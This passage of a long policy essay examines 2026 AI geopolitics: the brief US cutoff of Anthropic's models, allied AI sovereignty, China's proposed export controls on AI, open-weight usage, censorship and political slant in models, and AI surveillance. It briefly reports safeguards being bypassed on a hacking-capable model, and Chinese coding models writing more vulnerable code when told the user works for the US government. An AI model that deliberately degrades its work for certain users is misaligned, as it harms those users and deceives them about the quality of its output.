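*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless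 coding requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models, and computing power for their research.

None of these terms gave an allied government advance notice of another cutoff or a way to appeal one. The order had prohibited access by foreign nationals, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed about that access.

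In late June, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and released it only to a small set of approved customers, because the government had asked it to. Altman wrote that this wasn't quite the process his company thought optimal. The request had no legal force, but the government had shut down a competitor's best models on 12 June. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before trusted partners received them. That arrangement is also voluntary, but the shutdown gave developers a strong reason to take part.

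### A precaution or a kill switch

Officials had a report that strangers could get past the safeguards on one of the best hacking tools available. They stopped the service while engineers worked on a repair and then restored it, which nobody could have done with published weights. A mistaken shutdown of 18 days also does far less harm than a mistaken release that lets attackers into a power grid. Because Anthropic had to cut off everyone, American customers lost access along with foreign ones and had reason to complain. The Next Web notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and to fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, though officials never confirmed this.

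Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers nevertheless described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch". Their complaint still applies now that the service has returned. Under Pettit's theory, a French hospital that may use Fable 5 only while the Commerce Secretary permits it is subject to domination even if he never withdraws permission again. Anthropic could at least sue the American government, as it had over the Pentagon's blacklist. The hospital's patients didn't elect Lutnick, and their own government had no formal part in his decision.

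The allies also regained access quickly by luck, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it could have, Americans would have kept both models and had much less reason to object. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider controls based on users' nationality. Once those exist, a similar order would disrupt American businesses less, so Washington could keep it in force for longer.

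The order treated London and Beijing alike, shutting the most likely members of Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies out of his own company's best models along with everyone else. A coalition could reduce this danger by replacing discretion with published rules. In 2024, for example, the Commerce Department removed many licence requirements for exports to Australia and Britain. A similar rule for AI could name the countries that keep access during an emergency, set how serious a flaw must be to justify a cutoff, and require a review within days. A later administration could repeal the rule, but would have to do so publicly.

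Allies may still dislike how published rules treat them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. It gave 18 partners almost unrestricted access but left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, a NATO member. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in the middle tier might slowly "de-risk" from Washington, as Western governments had tried to do from China. It also pointed out that the framework controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American hardware unless their developers published them, which gave those countries a reason to favour openness. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

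Washington's own campaign to sell AI abroad suffered from the June order. In April 2026 the Commerce Department had opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies compete for federal help to sell complete packages of AI technology, tools and infrastructure to foreign partners. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) predicted that the programme's success might depend on satisfying buyers who wanted control over what they bought. IAPP's *A view from DC China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that executives thought the order might undercut the programme's foreign sales pitch. An essay in Lawfare goes further, calling it a fallacy that America can take most of the economic gains from AI by keeping its best models for itself. Amodei's plan depends on attracting allies with a share of the benefits,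 and they will value that share less if they think they could lose it overnight.

### What allies can build for themselves

"AI sovereignty" usually means control over how people build, use and govern AI within a country's borders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes it as a once-niche concern that many governments now treat as a priority. The worry began before June 2026. In January, Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning superpowers and giant cloud companies.

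Europe has put most of its money into computing power. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost roughly €500 million, including several years of operation. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund for five planned gigafactories, or €4 billion per site. At 100,000 chips per site, that is €40,000 per chip, including the building and equipment. The whole fund roughly equals the projected cost of a single leading cluster in 2028, according to the Oxford Martin memo on multinational development.

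Canada announced a C$2 billion compute strategy in 2024: up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to encourage private data centres, and C$300 million to help researchers and smaller companies pay for computing time. It also committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a Toronto developer, get computing power in Canada. Cohere chose a data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company whose data centres run on Nvidia chips.

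Putting a data centre in Europe therefore doesn't by itself end dependence on the United States. The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. A data centre owned and run by a European company avoids this problem but still needs imported chips.

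How much a dependency matters also depends on how soon a cutoff would hurt.

| What a country relies on | How soon it would feel a cutoff | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign AI service | The same day | Another service, or an open model on its own machines |
| A foreign-owned data centre | Days or weeks | Domestic data centres, at the prices above |
| Regular new open-weight models | Months, as its existing copies fall behind | Its own training, or another publisher |
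| Imported chips | Years, as its existing chips age | Almost nothing at present |

Domestic data centres and open weights protect well against a cutoff like the one in June, but much less against a long one, because Europe and Canada have no substitute for Nvidia's best chips. Europe could threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers need, but a trade war over chips would hurt both sides and take months to have an effect.

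Few national models are built from scratch. The newsletter Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls Mistral the closest thing to a frontier-class developer of open models outside America and China. It counts six national projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones from Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. An adapted model may handle Bulgarian or Danish much better, but it inherits most of its abilities from the original. Bulgaria's project later switched to Google's open Gemma models, so such projects can change suppliers as long as someone keeps publishing open models.

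Switzerland took a more independent route. In 2025 its federal universities released Apertus, a model they had trained from scratch on a public supercomputer, and published its weights, training data and methods. The project gave the country expertise and a model that outsiders can inspect, though not one near the frontier. Countries can also pool their efforts. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, brings together Mistral, the Indian developer Sarvam and several American companies to build open frontier models, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Its members share data, research and computing power, but they rely heavily on Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls.

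Much of what a government wants from AI doesn't require a frontier model. A tax office can sort letters, and a clinic can summarise patients' notes, with a year-old model. But finding flaws in a national power company's software before attackers do may require the newest model available, and foreign users of Mythos 5 had the most to lose in this kind of work. An ally that can't afford to replace everything would do best to secure the services that must keep running, and to press Washington for guaranteed access to the few models it can't replace.

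### When Beijing holds the switch

Many governments and companies see Chinese open weights as a way to avoid depending on America. After the June order, former US official Saif Khan predicted that much of the rest of the world would probably prefer Chinese open models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin" (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* objects that adopting the Chinese models uncritically only replaces one dependency with another.

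The two dependencies differ because Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded Chinese model running on a server in Lyon. A country can still come to rely on the next Chinese model, or on the cloud services and equipment used with the current one. Another Lawfare essay compares open weights to the subsidised equipment Chinese suppliers used to win telephone contracts in poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on such a network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over it.

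In early July 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models, similar to those Washington had just used, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the options went as far as barring public release of their best models. Later that month, in a speech in Shanghai, President Xi praised open source and also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

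On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a national catalogue of restricted exports. Six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, by the count in Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's analysis. The bans would cover tools that generate and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most protected legal category. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or architecture if the model met any one of three tests:

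- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetical operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit, but efficient models could stay under both numerical limits. Engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of one), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the compute limit.

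The ranking test closes that gap because it applies to any model that ranks high enough, however little it cost. It stops applying to a model as better ones appear, so a developer might need a licence in March but not in September. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that together the tests would cover almost any Chinese frontier model.

What happens to a restricted model then depends on how it reaches a foreign user.

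| Route to the foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| An app or online service run by the Chinese developer | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
| A new open-weight release | Licence, with approval promised on filing |
| A Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Licence, with the same fast approval possible |
| Weights supplied privately to a foreign company or cloud | Ordinary licence |

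Beijing's draft would leave services running, which keeps users dependent on a Chinese supplier, but would require a licence before they could get an independent copy. Officials would therefore decide whether the next set of weights is published. Washington's June order, by contrast, shut down a service but did not affect models already downloaded.

The promise to approve open-source releases quickly is an important concession, if officials keep it. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, describes the process as "immediate approval upon filing" and says most AI technology will remain free to export. Shivam cites the analyst Alex Colville, who said it was still unclear what this would mean in practice, and that the new paperwork could delay or prevent deals to run the best Chinese open models on foreign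 clouds.

One part of the package is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a requirement, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration also covers changes of ownership, even if no code crosses a border. The Indian Express connects this to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore before Meta bought it.

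The public consultation ended on 15 November, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the catalogue changes as a proposal. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported on 17 November that Chinese developers had already begun to adjust. Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their newest models' offensive hacking abilities, and Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Alibaba may also have wanted to sell access rather than keep giving its flagship model away, so its decision is weak evidence that the draft controls are making Chinese AI less open. Whatever the motive, foreign users can't download the new model's weights.

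The columnist Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off access to its open models now but is making clear that it can. Lutnick's letter left American models similarly available only as long as Washington allows it. A health ministry in Warsaw or Nairobi can protect itself against a cutoff by either government by keeping a tested copy of an open model and enough chips to run it, though the copy would fall further behind the frontier every month if new releases stopped.

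## Whether spreading models spreads power and values

Advocates of open weights expect published models to take power away from the few companies and governments that have the best AI. How much independence a health ministry gains from a downloaded model depends on how many chips it needs to run it. Many American officials fear that Chinese models will spread the Chinese government's values, and Altman's case for exporting American AI similarly assumes that exporting technology spreads values. A downloaded model is the same file everywhere, so researchers can test these claims by finding out who can run it and how it answers.

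### What it takes to run a free model

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, with most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about four bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an owner needs 20 of them just to hold the model. At $25,000 each, the price implied by the 2025 estimate for Llama 3.1, the chips would cost $500,000 before servers, networking and electricity.

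Serving Kimi K3 to many users at once takes more chips. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, lists 64 or more, which would cost $1.6 million at the same price per chip. It says the model is open, but most people who have a copy can't run it. Smaller models need less hardware but perform worse. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it.

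Serving a large public costs far more. In March 2025, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* that its whole service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, using an average of 1,814 Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that is about $87,000 a day, or $32 million a year, for models with less than a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters. A government could easily afford this, but few charities, newspapers or opposition parties could.

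Few organisations own that much hardware, and publishing a model's weights does not change who owns it or where it is. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while governments and universities fell behind. About 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so the exact shares are uncertain. The New York Times, using data from Oxford University, reported in June 2025 that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

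### The critique of "open" AI

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known argument that open models don't spread power. In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, published in Nature in 2024, they grant that openness can let outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it. But a working AI system also needs data, people to label and correct that data, software for building models, and computing power. A few large companies dominate most of these.

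Openness can even strengthen those companies. Most developers build models with PyTorch, which Meta created, or TensorFlow, which Google created. Outsiders who use these tools also improve them, and what they build fits easily into the systems of the company that made the tool. Widder and his co-authors also accuse companies of using the word "open" to win lighter regulation. They conclude that openness alone can't make AI democratic or competitive, and look to measures such as antitrust and privacy law.

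The figures on computing power support them, but their argument is less convincing about customers, who can gain bargaining power without owning chips. A closed model usually comes from its developer or a cloud company the developer has chosen, but any company with servers can offer an open one. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* (一色, 2026) counts more than 80 companies that serve models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Several of these companies may offer the same open model. The Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

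Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's machines and has paid Alibaba nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba can't raise the price of those copies or cut Airbnb off, as the developer of a closed model could. The American provider could do either, but Airbnb could then move the same model to another provider.

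Open weights move power from the developer to the owners of data centres, who have to compete for customers. Companies and hospitals gain from this. Citizens who fear their own government gain much less, because a government can pressure the data centres within its borders, whoever trained the models they run.

### Who uses whose models

In January 2026, closed models still had about 80% of usage, according to an estimate cited by Brookings. By August, open models had overtaken them on two services that developers use to reach many models at once. Uren (2026), in a column for Lawfare, reports the American figure below from OpenRouter's data. Moneycab's *Chinas KIs überrollen Deutschland und Europa* (2026) takes the European figure from a study by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives the results from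 a service similar to OpenRouter, run by the software company Vercel. The download shares come from Hugging Face's spring 2026 report.

| What the figure counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Chinese models 41%, American models 36.5% |
| Tokens requested from the United States through OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60% went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese |
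| Tokens requested from the European Union through OpenRouter | July and August 2026 | 58% went to Chinese models, up from about 15% a year earlier |
| Tokens through Vercel | August 2026 | 56% went to open-weight models, up from 13% in April |
| Spending through Vercel | August 2026 | 14% went to open-weight models |

Downloads are a poor measure of use because one company's automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while another company may download it once and serve millions of people. The shares also depend on how researchers count. In a 2025 study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, Chinese developers also led, but with only 17% of downloads, compared with 16% for American developers.

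OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring use but leave out most of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that they exclude developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and private servers. The figures therefore miss ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) points out that OpenAI never led OpenRouter's rankings, presumably because its customers buy from it directly. But the figures also understate the use of open models, because nobody counts those run on private servers.

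Low prices explain the rise of Chinese models better than free offers do. Journal du Net found that Chinese models overtook American ones for good on OpenRouter around 19 March 2026, but calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of the platform's traffic. According to Vercel's figures, closed models took 86% of the spending for 44% of the tokens, so an average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open model. Anthropic alone received 64% of spending through Vercel in August. Customers seem to send bulk work to cheap open models and pay for closed ones when the task is hard.

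The use of open models is quite concentrated. In the week to 22 November, a single DeepSeek model processed 31% of the tokens OpenRouter handled (65 trillion of 210 trillion). Many companies may host that model, but they all started with the same weights.

### The House committees' report

In April 2026 the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published on 20 November, draws on company documents, briefings and classified material. It examines three companies, whose details Bot Mutiny sets out:

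- Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs each.

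The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as frontier models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese equipment makers whose cheap hardware spread through rural American telephone networks until Congress set aside $5 billion to replace it. The committees suspect a deliberate strategy, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds other motives for open models: hedging against American limits on computing, creating customers for Chinese chips, and spreading Chinese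 technical standards to poorer countries.

The three cases only partly support the comparison. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. That is much easier than replacing equipment on a cell tower. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor's owner had already told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also has its own Grok models to promote, so it would have reason to make the change anyway.

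The committees' claim about tracing is better supported. A company can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Anysphere's customers discovered. The committees are also right that licence terms can change. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so a company that depends on the next version may have to pay for it.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also want a national programme for American open models, with public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is their best idea, though he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it. Public computing power would also address part of Widder's critique, which a ban on Chinese models wouldn't.

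### What Chinese models won't discuss

The chairmen write that a company that adopts a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". Chinese regulation gives this concern a concrete basis. A 2024 standard for public AI services in China, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The forbidden subjects include challenges to the socialist system. The standard doesn't bind a user in Ohio who has downloaded the weights, but a developer who trained a model to pass the test in China may publish the same model abroad.

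In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. When Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate. The difference between Chinese and American models was larger than the difference between asking in Chinese and in English, which suggests that developers' choices mattered as well as censored training data. Several of the models they tested are now old.

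The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested downloaded DeepSeek models in 2025, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the answers. The Manhattan Institute reports that the DeepSeek models' answers contained four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as those of American models. CAISI, which decided what counted as misleading, is part of a government that competes with China, but Pan and Xu's independent work also supports the finding.

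The language of the prompt affects censorship more in some models than in others. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. This is hard to reconcile with a think-tank claim, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". It also means that Chinese speakers, including those in Taiwan, Singapore or Vancouver, are the most exposed to the censorship.

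Chinese state propaganda affects American models too. Hannah Waight and colleagues, in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), found large amounts of it in public training data. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. To check the cause, they trained an open model further on state propaganda, and its answers also became more favourable. A government that controls what people publish in a language can therefore influence models that its own companies did not build.

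Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The Manhattan Institute reports that in June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. There is no public evidence that Beijing has planted a backdoor in any model. CrowdStrike had earlier found that DeepSeek wrote worse code after a mention of Tibet. It suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, though it could still leave a company with insecure software.

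### Whether retraining removes censorship

Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to train the censorship out. The search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, which it couldn't have done as a customer of DeepSeek's own service. Its experts listed about 300 censored topics, and its engineers retrained the model on roughly 40,000 questions about them in several languages. In Perplexity's own tests, the resulting model, R1 1776, answered freely, and its reasoning was about as good as the original's.

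Outside researchers found that the repair could be fragile. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776. It answered censored questions at full precision, but when they compressed it to save memory, it again refused some questions in line with the party's position. People compress models when they can't afford enough chips, so the users with the least computing power could get the most censored version of the same model.

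Chinese models often contain accurate information that their answers omit. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Helena Casademunt and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answered correctly. Training the models on general examples of honesty, with no mention of China, made them more truthful, although no method removed every falsehood.

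The technical obstacles are therefore modest, but someone has to make the effort. Airbnb has little reason to care how its support assistant answers questions about Tiananmen, but a school, library or news site has good reason to care and may not know which model its product uses. A rule requiring sellers to name the original model, like the provenance standard the House committees propose, would help these buyers more than a ban that treated tutoring and delivery apps alike.

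### The slant of Western models

If Chinese models can carry Chinese politics, American models might carry American politics. Maarten Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2026), asked 19 models in the six official languages of the United Nations to describe about 4,000 political figures, then to judge how favourable each description was. Western models described people associated with liberal values more favourably than models from other regions did. The language and the developer's home region both affected the results, but American models also differed from one another, so the company mattered too.

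In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived the slant. Readers saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. An answer that readers perceive as slanted may still be correct, since a correct answer can favour one party.

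In *IssueBench* (2025), Paul Röttger and colleagues tested language models with about 2.5 million realistic requests for help with writing on 212 political issues. The models, some of them made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had very similar biases, and on a subset of American issues all of them were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. The Chinese models probably learned much of this from the same English-language internet as the American ones. So a model's origin predicts its answers on Taiwan much better than its answers on American abortion law.

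The US government also puts political pressure on model developers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Whoever runs a model as a service can also change within hours what millions of people read. In May 2025, replies from xAI's Grok to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. A downloaded copy is safe from such sudden changes, though it may still have a slant from its original training.

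American researchers can still publish a study of slant in Grok or ChatGPT, companies may lawfully sell a model with the opposite slant, and customers can switch to it. Chinese regulation requires models to refuse some questions, so no public service in China is free to compete by answering them. A slanted model is therefore a smaller problem for pluralism in a free market than where the law requires the slant. But people in Ghana or Peru may only be able to choose between models that reflect an American's assumptions and models that reflect a Chinese official's.

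### Whether AI makes people more alike

Having many models to choose from protects pluralism only if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues doubted that they do. They collected some 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, and compared the replies of dozens of models. When 25 models, Chinese as well as American, each wrote 50 metaphors about time, almost all of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver, whichever country the model came from.

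AI suggestions can affect what people write themselves. In an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), 118 Indians and Americans wrote short pieces about topics such as food and festivals, some of them with AI autocomplete. The AI made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. When an Indian typed "S" to begin the name of the film star Shah Rukh Khan, the AI might suggest Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson.

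Biased AI writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about social issues such as the death penalty. Those whose assistant favoured one side moved towards it, and warning them about the bias didn't prevent the shift. The researchers had biased the assistants on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary assistants influence opinions.

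Not every experiment finds that AI makes people more alike. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people from over 40 countries ideas written by earlier participants or an AI, then asked for their own. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025) reports that groups who saw many AI ideas ended up with more varied ideas than groups who saw none. A list of examples may widen a person's thinking, while an assistant that finishes their sentences narrows it. All of these experiments were short, so they can't show what ten years of daily use would do to a country's newspapers or politics.

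Publishing weights helps only if people use them to make different models. For example, an Indian company could train a writing assistant on Indian authors.

### AI and protest in autocracies

An autocrat's use of AI matters more to liberty than the opinions his chatbot gives about him. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after unrest, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs.

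It is harder to show that these purchases reduced protest, because officials buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which officials can't control. People protest more when the weather is suitable, but suitable weather led to less additional unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, but it is much better than inferring from Xinjiang that surveillance works.

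The companies that won police contracts benefited too. They went on to produce more software, for both commercial and government customers, and became more likely to export. Three of the economists had earlier found that access to government surveillance data helped firms develop commercial products. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, which counts against the hope that an autocracy's AI industry must stagnate.

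*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions, but that doesn't prove the imports caused the decline, since a ruler may dismantle the courts and buy cameras for the same reason.

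For anyone who supplies AI to autocracies, the most useful warning signs are who is buying and when. An interior ministry that orders an AI system soon after mass protests probably wants it to suppress dissent. A Western lead in frontier AI can do only so much to prevent this, because police used AI surveillance effectively years before today's frontier models existed. Export controls on surveillance systems and the services that maintain them may do more for protesters in the next few years than extending the West's lead in language models by six months.

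A general model, though, is harder to control by product than a narrow tool like facial recognition. A company that sells a service can at least see some of the misuse. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug software for monitoring posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed to be sending reports to Chinese authorities. The software appeared to run on open models, including a version of Meta's Llama. OpenAI could close the accounts but Meta couldn't recall the model, a contrast OpenAI had an interest in publicising.

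A dissident can download the same model as the secret police, but the police also have cameras, identity records, phone company data and the chips to search it all. Amodei's idea of selling autocracies access to models for medicine but not for policing depends on offering the model only as a service and on the supplier checking how customers use it. The supplier has little commercial reason to check thoroughly.

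## Whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders

A supplier that checks its customers can turn away some criminals and some secret police, but nobody can screen the users of a model that anyone can download. For a few dangerous abilities, this difference could outweigh the whole liberal case for spreading AI.

Suppose a model could give anyone the means to kill millions, and one person in a million would use it to do so. If five people have the model, the chance that at least one of them would is 0.0005%. With a thousand people it is about 0.1%, and with a million it is 63%. (The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of people who would do it and *n* is the number who have the model.) Madison's rival powers restrain one another because each can resist the others' attempts to rule, but they can't deter someone who wants to destroy and doesn't mind dying. Unless wide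 access also strengthens defence, each additional person with the model adds to the danger.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nobody has shown that such a model exists. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom works out what would follow if a similarly dangerous technology existed. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His main example is "easy nukes", an imaginary history in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from household materials.

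Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

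Changing people's motives would help little. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one person with a sufficiently powerful technology would be enough. That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global government. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck that continuously films and records them, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A country that refused because its constitution protected privacy would endanger everyone else, so other countries would have grounds for complaint. He adds that one superpower could, in theory, become dominant enough to impose the system on the rest of the world.

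Amodei fears much the same surveillance system in the hands of a dictator. Bostrom also warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that whoever captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't decide whether the system is worth these risks. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument about timing is harder to dismiss. Governments would need years to build such a system, but might have only days between a dangerous discovery and its first use. They could build it early and leave it mostly idle, but he admits that this would make oppression more likely.

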